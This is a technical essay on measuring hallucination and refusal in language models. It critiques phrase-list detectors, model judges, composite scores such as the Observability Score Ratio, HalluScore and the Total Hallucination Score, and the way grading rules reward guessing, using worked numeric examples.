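Phrase lists can do much better than this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mix unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Three of the researchers labelled each answer. On the 401 answers where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80), compared with 96.3% (kappa 0.93) for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals.

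Leaving out the 49 disputed answers raises both detectors' scores. On all 450 answers, phrase matching agreed with individual annotators 84.1% to 87.6% of the time, depending on the annotator, still well above the 77.5% in the biology test. WildGuard agreed with them 88.0% to 94.9% of the time. It agreed with the majority label on 89.5% of the answers, which implies that it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed ones.

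Part of the difference between the two tests probably comes from the models. Phrase lists work well on models that open their refusals with a stock apology. The biology test used answers from 32 models, many of which refused in other ways. Differences in how models word their refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 40% of requests in its own words and the list catches 40% of those refusals, while model B refuses 30% with a stock apology and the list catches 90% of those. Ignoring false alarms, the list reports 16% for A and 27% for B. Applying the same correction to both models raises both estimates without changing their order. Each model needs its own error rates, and a sample of 200 answers from 32 models includes only about six per model.

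The prompts matter even more, because the lists in both tests match refusals of the kind that safety training encourages, and models rarely use that language when a question has no valid answer. Du and Hu found no such language in the responses to the 50 impossible prompts they checked for each combination of model and subject. The models sometimes objected, for example by explaining that a value was undefined, but almost never with "I cannot" or "I do not know".

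A detector based on the wording of stock refusals would have missed much of Du and Hu's main result. They changed the internal numbers of Mistral 7B to make it treat more prompts as invalid. On maths prompts, at one strength of the intervention, objections of any kind rose by 32.7 percentage points relative to a random change, while stock refusals rose by only 6.0. In half of their 96 test conditions, the unmodified models produced too few stock refusals for the researchers to measure any effect on refusals. They replaced an earlier keyword detector with a written rubric that also covered other kinds of objection.

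A phrase list written for nonsense questions can have the same problem. The phrases Ashita Orbis searched for in the BullshitBench answers missed about two thirds of the clear pushback, so they could not have replaced the judges, though they might have made a reasonable first filter.

Refusal and pushback also overlap only partly. In one XSTest example, the model was asked why black olives are so much weaker than men. It replied that food has no strength or weakness and called the question offensive. This is clearly pushback, because the reply rejects the premise, but the annotators disagreed about whether it was a refusal. WildGuard labelled it as one. In another case, the model was asked where to take a friend for dinner, and it asked what food the friend liked. WildGuard labelled that reply as a refusal too, though it contains no objection. High accuracy on refusals therefore doesn't show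 that a detector can count corrections of false premises.

### The Observability Score Ratio

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, used the Observability Score Ratio to measure how much reasoning about factuality an answer shows the reader. The score combines three phrase lists.

| List | Phrases | Examples | Matches for full marks | Weight | Value of one match |
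|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14 | because, therefore, considering | 5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Metadata | 14 | verified, source, whisper | 3 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Disclaimers | 22 | fictional, note that, allegedly | 5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

If an answer has *r* matches on the first list, *m* on the second and *d* on the third, then

OSR = 0.4 × min(r/5, 1) + 0.3 × min(m/3, 1) + 0.3 × min(d/5, 1)

The software then raises results below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowers results above 0.95 to 0.95. Higher values are meant to be better.

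The search ignores capitalization and matches any run of characters, even inside a longer word. "Rating" therefore matches "generating" and "operating", and "certainty" matches "uncertainty". Some listed phrases also contain others, so one expression can count as two matches. "Unverified" contains "verified", "fictional" contains "fiction", and "it is important to note that" matches two disclaimers. Both "verified" and "unverified" raise the score, although they have opposite meanings.

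Consider two invented answers to the question about Lovelace's medal:

> Lovelace received the Copley Medal because the committee, considering several sources, admired her plan for generating music.

> Lovelace never won the Copley Medal.

The first answer is false. It has two matches for reasoning ("because" and "considering") and two for metadata ("source" inside "sources" and "rating" inside "generating"), so it scores 0.16 + 0.20, or 0.36. The second answer is true and corrects the premise, but it matches nothing and gets the minimum of 0.05. The ratio isn't meant to measure truth, but it doesn't measure openness about reasoning here either, because the first answer scores higher while revealing nothing about how the model reached its claim.

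Gosmar and Dahl applied the ratio to 310 prompts, each of which passed through three stages that used the same model, Llama 3.1, with different instructions. The first stage wrote a confident answer without disclaimers, the second replaced unsupported claims with more cautious wording, and the third produced the final text for the user. Of the 310 final answers, 197 scored exactly 0.05. Even the least valuable match is worth 0.06, so these answers must contain none of the 50 phrases. The ratio cannot distinguish between them, so a careful correction in plain words scores the same as a confident invention.

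The average was 0.153 after the first stage, 0.378 after the second and 0.083 after the third. Gosmar and Dahl found that the rise after the second stage came from the message format rather than from more open answers. The second stage sends its answer in one field and its own assessment of the answer in two others, `whisper_context` and `whisper_value`. The software searched the entire message, and one of the listed metadata phrases is "whisper", so the field names produced a match whatever the assessment contained.

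These annotation markers appeared in 99.7% of second-stage messages and only 1.9% of third-stage ones. Words such as "verified" and "certainty" each appeared in about seven out of ten second-stage messages, but in fewer than one in ten final answers. The metadata list accounted for 85% of the fall between the two stages. When Gosmar and Dahl recalculated the ratio using only the answer field, the averages were 0.153, 0.101 and 0.083, so the apparent improvement at the second stage became a decline.

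Answer length explains little of this, since second-stage answers averaged 60 words and final ones 45. The ratio reflected the extra fields, which the third stage was designed to remove. Gosmar and Dahl now report the ratio separately as a diagnostic of the message format and leave it out of their main total.

Gosmar and Dahl also compared the disclaimer list with a model judge that scored how often each answer labelled its content as fictional or hypothetical. The two measures were almost uncorrelated at the first stage (−0.11) and the third (−0.07), and moderately correlated at the second (0.34). They interpret this as evidence that the measures capture different things, which is plausible, since 18 of the 22 phrases have nothing to do with fiction. But a measure that gives most answers its minimum score can't correlate strongly with anything, and the comparison can't show whether either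 measure is right.

### Writing instructions for a model judge

A model judge can recognise that "His Nobel Prize was in physics" corrects a question that assumes the prize was in chemistry, even though the answer contains no stock phrase. The evaluator gives the judge a rubric with definitions of the labels and instructions for difficult cases. The judge also needs the question, because an answer on its own rarely shows whether the model accepted a false premise. If the evaluator knows what is wrong with the question, they can add a short note so that the judge doesn't have to work it out.

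Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how 16 models refuse harmful requests and noticed that some answers announce a refusal and then comply, while others do the reverse. Their rubric therefore has the judge label what the answer delivers, regardless of what it announces. The judge then labels the reason and the wording only for answers that don't comply, including whether the refusal was explicit or left for the user to infer.

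Dasu and colleagues wrote six decision rules for their programming benchmark and adjusted them against human labels. One rule counts a warning followed by code as a hallucination. It would probably also count the invented answer that doubts Lovelace's ceremony but confirms her medal. A phrase list cannot apply such a rule, because the rule depends on the meaning of the rest of the answer.

A note meant to help the judge can also mislead it. When Dasu and colleagues gave the judge an empty answer from a model that had reached its output limit, along with a note explaining that the task was impossible, the judge often labeled the answer "refusal". They added an automatic rule that labels such answers before the judge sees them, which affected 33 of 6,137 answers. The judge's label was sometimes a fair guess about what the model would have written. When they sampled new answers to nine prompts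 on which one model had reached its limit, six of the new answers were refusals.

Even a detailed rubric leaves room for disagreement about answers that combine an objection with an attempt to answer. Du and Hu labelled their results with the help of a language model, then checked difficult cases and samples in a second model-assisted pass. In one set of programming answers, the second pass rejected 10 of 37 apparent changes from answering to objecting, nine of them mainly because of such mixed answers.

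The rule for what counts as an objection can also change the estimated size of an effect. When Du and Hu broadened their rule, the number of Mistral's original programming answers that qualified rose from 14 to 27, and the estimated effect of an intervention that suppressed such objections fell from 71 percentage points to 44. The intervention clearly had an effect under both rules, but anyone quoting its size should also give the rule.

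### Checking a judge against people

The table compares labels from Dasu and colleagues' judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with human labels for 138 answers from different models and kinds of prompt. "Correct" here means a grounded answer that isn't a refusal, such as one that fixes a misspelled package name.

| Human label | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 |
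| Refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 47 |

The judge agreed with people on 130 answers, or 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. It found every refusal but labelled three hallucinations as refusals. It counted 47 hallucinations, close to the human count of 45, because mistakes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

The 94% is probably a little too high. The annotators first labelled the answers without seeing the judge's output, then rechecked every answer on which they and the judge disagreed. This can correct human mistakes, but it can only raise the agreement or leave it unchanged, because nobody rechecks the answers on which the annotator and the judge made the same mistake. A fairer procedure would also recheck a sample of the answers on which they agreed, without telling the annotators which ones those were.

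Agreement was much lower on how the model hallucinated. The judge chose between four behaviours: confident fabrication, a warning followed by compliance, quietly solving a different task, and empty or broken output. Among the 42 answers that both sides called hallucinations, they agreed on the behaviour only 67% of the time. Confident fabrication made up about two thirds of all hallucinations in the full benchmark, so two people assigning labels at random in the benchmark's proportions would agree about 49% of the time. If the sample had similar proportions, 67% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35.

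With 42 answers, the true agreement could also be anywhere from about 53% to 81%, and Dasu and colleagues describe these results as indicative. The uncertainty matters when giving partial credit for warnings, because the judge's estimate that 19% of hallucinations contained a warning depends on this weaker label. The overall hallucination rate uses the stronger one.

Li and colleagues found a similar difference between broad and detailed labels. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers and agreed on whether every one complied. Their judge, GPT-5.5, used the same definitions and 25 examples that were not in the test. It matched the final human labels for compliance on 95% of answers, and for the reason for refusing on 93.5% of refusals. Agreement was lower on whether the model had provided a useful alternative (83.1%) and whether it had suggested a morally better course of action (80.5%).

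Their results also show why percentage agreement alone can mislead. For explanations that come before a refusal, the judge agreed with people on 96.1% of 77 answers, but the kappa was only 0.55. Such explanations were rare, so most of the agreement came from both sides marking them as absent. For hedges, agreement was 100% because neither the people nor the judge found any, so the result provides no evidence that the judge can recognise one. An evaluator who wants to count hedges needs to test the judge on a set that contains plenty of them, even if they are uncommon in ordinary answers.

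How often people agree with each other sets a practical limit on these figures. In Joad and colleagues' test, pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the answers, so a judge with 95% agreement may already be as consistent as another person. Evaluators can still improve the labels by defining the categories more clearly. For example, asking whether an answer corrects the false premise would have settled the disagreement over the black olives.

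### Using several judges

Some evaluators use a panel, as BullshitBench does with its three judges, in the hope that one model's mistakes will be outvoted. Suppose that each judge is right 90% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Most of the panel is then right on 97.2% of answers:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If 6% of the answers mislead all three judges, and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only about 93.5% of the time. The judges also agree unanimously on those answers, which makes the panel look more reliable than it is. They are also likely to share an error if they all receive the same wrong note about a question. For example, the note may say that a package doesn't exist, when someone has registered it since the evaluator wrote the note.

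Dasu and colleagues mention that judges can favour their own output. This bias is unlikely to have affected their ranking directly, because their judge is an Anthropic model and they tested no Anthropic models. It is a greater concern for BullshitBench, where every judge comes from a company whose models are ranked. Gosmar and Dahl used Llama 3.1 both to write the answers and to grade them, and judges from other model families later matched human labels more closely than the original evaluator.

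Publishing each judge's scores separately lets readers see whether a model's rank depends on a judge from its own family. If all the judges give the same ranking, favouritism towards their own family is a less likely explanation, but they could still share a bias towards a certain style of objection. To check for that, people need to label some of the answers on which the judges all agreed, as well as those on which they disagreed.

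## Combining the counts into one number

Suppose two models answer the question about Ada Lovelace's Copley Medal. Answer A accepts that she won it and makes 20 further claims, 4 of them false. Answer B says that she never won it and makes 4 further claims, 1 of them false. Among the further claims, A has more false ones (4 against 1) but a lower error rate (20% against 25%). To say which answer hallucinates more, an evaluator has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of fault against the others. Every formula implies such a decision, even if nobody made it deliberately.

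### Per answer, per claim or per 100 words

A count of false claims per answer ignores true claims, so A's 16 true claims don't offset its 4 false ones. This is reasonable if a reader might act on any claim separately. But the count tends to rise with length, so it favours models that write short answers.

A rate per claim lets true claims make up for false ones. B could match A's 20% by adding one true claim, which would make 1 of its 5 claims false, and get a lower rate than A by adding a second. The added claims could be as trivial as "Lovelace was a person", so the rate has the same padding problem that Jiang and colleagues demonstrated with biographies.

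A rate per 100 words depends on how many words each claim takes. If A has 4 false claims in 250 words and B has 1 in 80, A has 1.6 per 100 words and B has 1.25, so B looks better. If B made the same claims in 50 words, it would have 2 per 100 and look worse. B ranks better than A only when it is longer than 62.5 words, and adding a greeting and a disclaimer to the 50-word version could be enough to get it there.

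The evaluator must also decide how to average over many answers. Pooling the claims in A and B gives 5 false claims out of 24, or 20.8%, while averaging their two rates gives 22.5%. Pooling gives long answers more influence than short ones, whereas averaging the rates weights all answers equally.

These choices affect comparisons between real models. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,170 questions about images. Their simplest measure marks each answer as hallucinated or not. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 32.2% of answers and GPT-5.1 in 25.8%. But Gemini models write more, which gives them more chances to trigger a detector. When the researchers split the answers into claims, Gemini no longer looked substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT, so they recommend claim-level checks.

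In their comparison with human annotators, though, the yes-or-no verdict correlated better with the human judgments (0.52) than the share of faulty claims did (0.36). People who judge an answer as a whole may agree best with a score that also rates the whole answer. Still, a rate per claim isn't necessarily closer to what readers notice than a single verdict is.

### Putting the components on one scale

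The number of false claims has no upper limit, while accepting a premise is a yes-or-no event. If an evaluator adds the two directly, A scores 5, of which 4 points come from false claims. The choice of units also implicitly sets the weights, so stating the false-claim rate as 20 instead of 0.20 makes it count a hundred times as much.

One remedy is to cap the count, as with phrase lists, using min(false claims / cap, 1). With a cap of 5, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2. With a cap of 10 they score 0.4 and 0.1, and with a cap of 1 they both score 1. Using a cap means assuming that false claims beyond it do no further harm. The cap also determines how many false claims count as much as one accepted premise. If the two components have equal weight, that number is five with a cap of 5 and ten with a cap of 10.

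Another remedy is to rescale each component so that the best answer in the set scores 0 and the worst scores 1. If A and B are the only answers and their false-claim rates differ by five percentage points, A scores 0 and B scores 1. Adding a third answer in which every claim is false lowers B's score from 1 to 0.06, although B hasn't changed. These scores can therefore be compared only within one set of answers or models.

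### Which way each component points

Pushback should lower a total that measures hallucination. If pushback is worth 0.1, B should score 0.25 − 0.10, or 0.15. If the formula adds pushback instead of subtracting it, B scores 0.35 and is penalized for correcting the user. The published formula for the Total Hallucination Score contains this error.

A component's scores sometimes run in the opposite direction from the one its definition suggests. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six automatic hallucination detectors. In the paper's later version, which tests four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three of the six tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers. One of the three measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it lacks the information to answer correctly, but these models' answers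 varied more when they were correct.

Cherif reversed the three scores after seeing this. Even then, the detector that retrieves outside evidence had an AUC of 0.454, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from chance, so its direction may change with the kind of question. An evaluator should check each component's direction on labelled answers, then again on different ones.

### Weights, and where the ranking turns

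Let *f* be the share of false claims. Let *P* be 1 if the answer accepts the premise and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be 1 if the answer challenges it and 0 otherwise. With a penalty *a* and a credit *c*, the score is

H = f + aP − cC

where lower is better. A scores 0.20 + a and B scores 0.25 − c, so B is better whenever a + c is more than 0.05.

| Penalty for acceptance | Credit for pushback | A | B | Better answer |
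|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.24 | A |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.225 | tie |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.00 | B |

In an answer with 20 claims, one false claim changes the score by 0.05. A therefore wins only if accepting an award that never happened and failing to correct it are together less serious than getting one more detail wrong. I doubt many people would accept that, so B's lead is fairly secure even though nobody can say exactly what *a* and *c* should be. If the formula used the number of false claims instead of the rate, B would win with any penalty and credit of the right sign.

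The weight of a fixed penalty depends on the number of claims in the answer. With *a* at 0.1, accepting the premise lowers the score as much as two false claims do in a 20-claim answer, but less than half as much as one does in a 4-claim answer. An evaluator who wants the penalty to equal the same number of false claims in every answer has to use counts, which are biased against long answers.

The penalty and the credit also overlap. If every answer either accepts the premise or challenges it, C equals 1 − P, and the formula becomes

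H = f − c + (a + c)P

If every answer either warns the user or goes along with the request, but not both, the credit lowers every score by the same amount, and only the sum of the two weights affects the ranking. An evaluator who sets both weights at 0.1 therefore gives the premise a total weight of 0.2. The weights affect the ranking separately when some answers do both, for example by warning the user and then complying, or do neither.

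A credit of 0.25 also cancels B's false claim completely, so B scores as well as a flawless answer to an ordinary question. A larger credit takes B's score below zero, and zero no longer means an answer without hallucination. If each answer does one or the other, a larger penalty with no credit produces the same ranking and keeps the scale readable. An evaluator who wants a credit should restrict it to questions with a false premise, or models will earn it for needless objections to valid ones.

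### Adding or multiplying

Adding or averaging components lets a strong one make up for a weak one. Suppose 95% of the claims in one answer are true but only 10% have a traceable source, while another answer scores 50% on both. Their averages are 0.525 and 0.50, so the first answer scores higher. If the evaluator instead multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root (the geometric mean), the first answer gets 0.31 and the second still gets 0.50. Multiplication suits an evaluator who thinks a serious failure of one kind should pull down the whole score.

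With yes-or-no components, multiplication can be too harsh. If accepting a premise makes one factor zero, the total is zero, and A ties with an answer in which every claim is false. A milder version multiplies the share of true claims by a factor *q* below 1 when the answer accepts the premise. A then scores 0.80q against B's 0.75, so B ranks higher when q is below about 0.94. For these two answers, that threshold is close to the sum's, because a 6% reduction of 0.80 is about the same five points.

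The two forms differ more on bad answers, because multiplication takes fewer points off an answer whose score is already low. A 10% discount for accepting a false premise takes 8 points off A but only 2 off an answer in which a fifth of the claims are true. A fixed penalty would take 10 points off both.

### HalluScore

Cherif combines three components by multiplication in a metric called HalluScore, which is unrelated to the question-answering benchmark of that name:

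HalluScore = (1 − e)^0.4 × s^0.3 × (1 − u)^0.3

Here *e* is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, *s* is a measure of coherence, and *u* is the share of claims that the checker can't trace to any source in the prompt or the retrieved evidence. A higher score is better. Cherif calls *u* the fabrication rate, but some of these claims may be true. A claim that contradicts verified facts will usually have no source either, so it lowers the terms for both *e* and *u*, and its effective exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.4.

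The software measures coherence by converting each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the sentence is about, and then averaging the similarity between every pair of sentences in the answer. Sentences on the same subject get similar numbers whether or not they are true or logically consistent with each other. "Lovelace won the medal in 1844" and "Lovelace won the medal in 1845" would be almost identical by this measure, although they contradict each other. An answer that repeated a single false sentence would have perfect coherence, and an accurate answer that moved from Lovelace's mathematics to her family would score lower because it changed subject.

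The coherence term has a large effect on the total. Reducing coherence from 1 to 0.5 lowers the total by 19%. With the other terms held fixed, the factual error rate would have to reach about 41% to cause the same drop.

HalluScore has no component for false premises. If A and B are equally coherent and their false claims are also untraceable, A scores higher, because the terms for errors and sources multiply to 0.86 for A and 0.82 for B. B could score higher than A if it were at least 17% more coherent, but coherence is unrelated to the medal.

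The first version of the paper reports a correlation of 0.41 between HalluScore and experts' ratings of answer quality. The correlation was 0.32 for factual errors alone, 0.28 for fabrication, 0.21 for coherence, and 0.36 for a plain average of the three. HalluScore had an advantage over the plain average because Cherif chose its weights to maximize agreement with expert ratings on a validation set. The experts had also been asked to consider coherence, so the 0.21 is not evidence that more coherent answers are more likely to be true.

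That study had only 24 questions. If the correlation was calculated from 24 answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.70, so the difference between 0.36 and 0.41 means very little.

The later version, with 150 questions, reports a correlation of 0.103 on held-out data. Without reversing the three backward detectors, it was −0.208. Cherif calls the 0.103 statistically significant, but with only 180 held-out answers, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. The same correlation would be significant across all 600 answers in the study.

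The two figures come from very different tests, so they don't show that HalluScore got worse. The first compares the score with human experts on models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the second compares it with automated stand-ins for quality on much smaller models. Still, a correlation of 0.103 is weak, accounting for about 1% of the variation. Hallucination rates in the later data ranged from 2.5% on one set of questions to 93% on another, so even a score that only told those two sets apart might have been expected to correlate more strongly.

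### When a guess pays

When a model declines to answer, its response contains no claims, so a false-claim rate can't be calculated for it. On short factual questions, evaluators often give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models graded this way to students taking a hard exam. A model optimized for such a test learns to guess, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never will.

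*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about right-or-wrong grading. It adds that developers often train models on human preferences, which creates a second pressure because people tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k*, and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects p − k(1 − p) points from a guess, which is more than zero when

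p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. With a penalty of k = 1, as in the AA-Omniscience index of Jackson and colleagues, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. By setting the penalty, the evaluator decides how many right answers make up for a wrong one. A penalty of 1 may be fair in a trivia quiz, but a pharmacist would presumably want a much higher one.

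The next table shows how much the choice matters for two hypothetical models. Both can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 50, the first model guesses and gets 10 right, while the second abstains.

| Measure | Guesses | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 0% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 50 |

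The guesser scores higher than the abstaining model on accuracy but lower on the other two measures. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, the guesser scores 60 − 40*k*, which is higher than the abstaining model's score only when *k* is below 0.25. At *k* = 0.25, a guess must have a 20% chance of being right to break even, and 20% of the guesser's guesses are right.

The threshold only helps a model that can estimate its chance of being right accurately. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overconfident. A model that estimates a 70% chance of being right, but is right 40% of the time, will keep guessing under the AA-Omniscience rule and lose an average of 0.2 points per guess. The penalty still exposes this overconfidence because the losses lower the model's score.

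Kalai and colleagues would rather change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards than add more hallucination tests. Their argument seems right about incentives, because a separate hallucination score has little influence if developers still compete mainly on accuracy.

Scores for long answers also contain a threshold for how likely a claim must be to be true before adding it improves the expected score, though evaluators rarely state it. The threshold is lower for answers that already have a higher rate of false claims. Another claim lowers A's expected false-claim rate if it has more than an 80% chance of being true, and B's if it has more than a 75% chance.

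### Frequency and density

An evaluator can also count kinds of error instead of individual errors. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, did this for legal agents, which are language models that plan, search for laws and cases, and work through a task in several steps. Their benchmark has 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. A model judge reads each run and decides whether it contains any of 27 types of error, 19 in the legal content and 8 in the agent's procedure, such as misreading a search result. They compute two measures:

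frequency = runs with at least one type of error / all runs

density = types of error found in a run / types that could apply to it, averaged over runs

A and B tie on frequency because both contain an error. Frequency also rises with length, because a longer text has more chances to contain an error. The legal results fit this pattern. Nearly every open-ended case analysis contained a legal error, compared with about 81% of the tasks that asked for a predicted judgment. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shorter outputs in the judgment tasks left less room for mistakes.

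Density measures the variety of errors, not their number. If all four of A's false claims are wrong dates, they count as one type. If ten types could apply, A and B would both have a density of 10%, leaving the premise aside. Density also depends on how many types could apply. If only five could apply to B's task, its density would be 20% for the same mistake.

The best system can differ between the two measures. For legal content, Qwen3.6-27B in the ReAct framework had the lowest frequency of the 18 systems tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro in the LawThinker framework had the lowest density.

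| System | Frequency of legal errors | Density of legal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B with ReAct | 87.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with LawThinker | 88.1% | 25.8% |

Frequency does little to distinguish the 18 systems, because all of them fell between 87.5% and 94.4%. The rates are high partly because the researchers kept closed-ended questions only if six other models had failed them on every attempt.

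False alarms by the judge may also raise frequency. If a judge wrongly flagged each of 27 types 2% of the time, 42% of flawless runs would get at least one flag. The judge agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of a sample of 1,395 decisions, so a false-alarm rate of 2% is quite possible. The same mistakes would affect density much less, adding only two percentage points to the score of a flawless run.

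The 27 types are also not independent. Confusion about the rank of legal sources and mixed-up doctrinal positions occurred in the same run seven times as often as chance would predict. The researchers suspect a shared cause. If so, a score that adds up the types counts one misunderstanding twice.

### Weighting by risk

All of these formulas treat a wrong date in a film quiz and a wrong dose in a medical answer as equally bad. In their test on images, Zhou, Song and colleagues gave every question a risk level *r* from 1 to 5 and used it to weight the average:

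risk-weighted score = sum of (r × score) / sum of r

If a model scores 0.20 on a question with risk 1 and 0.80 on a question with risk 5, its ordinary average is 0.50 and its risk-weighted average is 0.70. This weighting counts a fault at level 5 as five times as bad as one at level 1. Annotators who assign levels are probably ranking the questions by danger, and a ranking doesn't show how many times more dangerous one question is than another.

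The risk level also applies to the whole question rather than to each claim. A and B answer the same question, so the weighting can't change which ranks higher. Within a single medical answer, a wrong dose still counts no more than a wrong date for the drug's approval.

The researchers report that risk weighting improved agreement with human annotators, but agreement clearly improved for only one of four measures. When a model judge scored the severity of the whole answer from 0 to 10, weighting raised the correlation from 0.574 to 0.602. Weighting lowered the correlation for the share of faulty claims from 0.356 to 0.330 and barely changed it for the other two measures. Weighting by risk can still be right when agreement doesn't improve, because it is meant to reflect harm, which annotators may not have been considering.

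### Publishing the components

If one model is better than another on every component, it wins under any weights with the right signs. The weights affect which model wins only when the components disagree, which is when readers most need to see the components themselves. For A and B, reporting "4 of 20 claims false, premise accepted" and "1 of 4 claims false, premise challenged" takes one line and lets readers apply their own weights.

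A total can hide many errors, as the results for the legal agents show. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that, on average, 68% of the runs that reached the right answer on objective questions had at least one legal error along the way, and 37% had at least one procedural error.

| System | Correct runs with a legal error | Correct runs with a procedural error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
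| Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker | 78% | 85% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with ReAct | 61% | 8% | 34.5% |

About four fifths of GPT-5.4's improvement comes from procedure, and most of its correct answers still rest on a legal error. A law firm choosing between these systems would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the average, which makes GPT-5.4 look far more reliable.

Sometimes an evaluator needs a single ordering, such as when choosing which version of a model to release. Minimum standards can then replace some of the weights. The evaluator might exclude every model that accepts more than 5% of false premises and wrongly challenges more than 2% of valid questions, then rank the rest by false-claim rate. These limits are also judgments, but readers can see exactly what they are and whether they disagree. An evaluator who prefers a weighted total can publish the weights at which the ranking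 changes, such as the 0.05 for A and B, so that readers know how far their own priorities would have to differ to change the order.

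## The Total Hallucination Score and its correction

In January 2025, Diego Gosmar and Deborah Dahl introduced the Total Hallucination Score (THS) in *Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*. They tested whether a chain of language models could repair a hallucinated answer by reviewing it twice. In the first version of the paper, they reported that the two reviews reduced the average score by 2,737%. In November 2026, they corrected the sign of one of the score's four components, withdrew the percentages, and attributed the improvement to how the reviewed answers were labelled as fiction.

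### Four components and a sign

| Component | What it counts | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim density (FCD) | Claims that look like historical, scientific or other verifiable facts, per 100 words | Lower |
| Factual grounding references (FGR) | Appeals to real-world evidence, such as "historical records" | Lower |
| Fictional disclaimer frequency (FDF) | Words that mark the text as fiction, such as "myth" or "imagined", per 100 words | Higher |
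| Explicit contextualization score (ECS) | Statements such as "no real-world basis", per 100 words | Higher |

None of the four measures requires checking whether a claim is true, so an accurate date raises the claim density as much as an invented one.

The first version combined the components as

THS = (FCD − FGR − FDF − ECS) / N

where N is the number of agents, meaning the models in the chain, and a lower score is better. The corrected formula is

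THS = (FCD + FGR − FDF − ECS) / N

The experiment used three agents and gave each component a weight of 0.25, so in practice the divisor was 12.

The first formula's only sign error was to subtract references to evidence. By definition, fewer such references should lower the score, because the text then presents itself as less factual. Under the first formula, an answer about an imaginary kingdom got a lower, and therefore better, score if it cited "archaeological findings". Both formulas correctly subtract disclaimers and framing.

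Even with the right signs, the definitions can favour a false answer. "Lovelace never won the Copley Medal" has one claim in six words, or 16.7 claims per 100 words, and scores about 1.39 with a divisor of 12. "According to myth and lore, Lovelace received the Copley Medal" has one claim and two fiction words in ten words, or 10 and 20 per 100, so it scores (10 − 20)/12, or −0.83. Lower is better, so the second answer beats the first, although no such myth exists. Nothing is subtracted from the first answer's score for framing because it has no fiction to label.

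### The instructions behind the improvement

A model based on OpenAI's o1 wrote the 310 prompts. Each one is a request to explain or describe something that mixes the real with the fantastic, such as the cuisine of a civilization living beneath Mount Kilimanjaro.

The first agent, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered the prompt. Its instructions included "Do not ever add any explicit disclaimer wherever content is speculative or fictional". The second agent, GPT-4o, rewrote the answer for clarity and accuracy, with explicit disclaimers wherever the content was speculative or fictional, "even if it is a repetition". It also sent the third agent a short summary of the hallucinations and a longer explanation. The third agent, also GPT-4o, refined the text under the same instruction to add disclaimers.

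Gosmar and Dahl thus told the first agent to leave out what two of the four components count, and the other two agents to add it. If the models followed their instructions, the score was almost certain to fall, even if every invented detail stayed in the text. A sentence such as "this is purely fictional" can count toward both components, so in a 100-word answer it would lower the score by about 0.17, more than the average improvement from both reviews.

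The experiment also can't show whether the chain itself helped. It didn't compare the chain with a single model that was free to add disclaimers, and the reviewers were a stronger model than the one they corrected.

A fourth model, also GPT-4o, rated the answers. It received all three together, labeled with the agents' names. Two of the names contain the word "Reviewer", which could easily have revealed which answers were expected to look better. The published instructions list the four components to be rated with numbers, but don't define them or give a scale.

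### The Library of Avencord under both formulas

One prompt is about the architecture and scholarly contributions of the lost Library of Avencord, which is said to hold writings from extraterrestrial visitors. The table shows the evaluator's ratings of the three answers and their totals under each formula.

| Answer | FCD | FGR | FDF | ECS | First formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
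| First agent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.0083 | +0.0083 |
| Second agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.0333 | −0.0167 |
| Third agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.0667 | −0.0333 |

For the third answer, the calculations are

(0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4) / 12 = −0.0667

(0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4) / 12 = −0.0333

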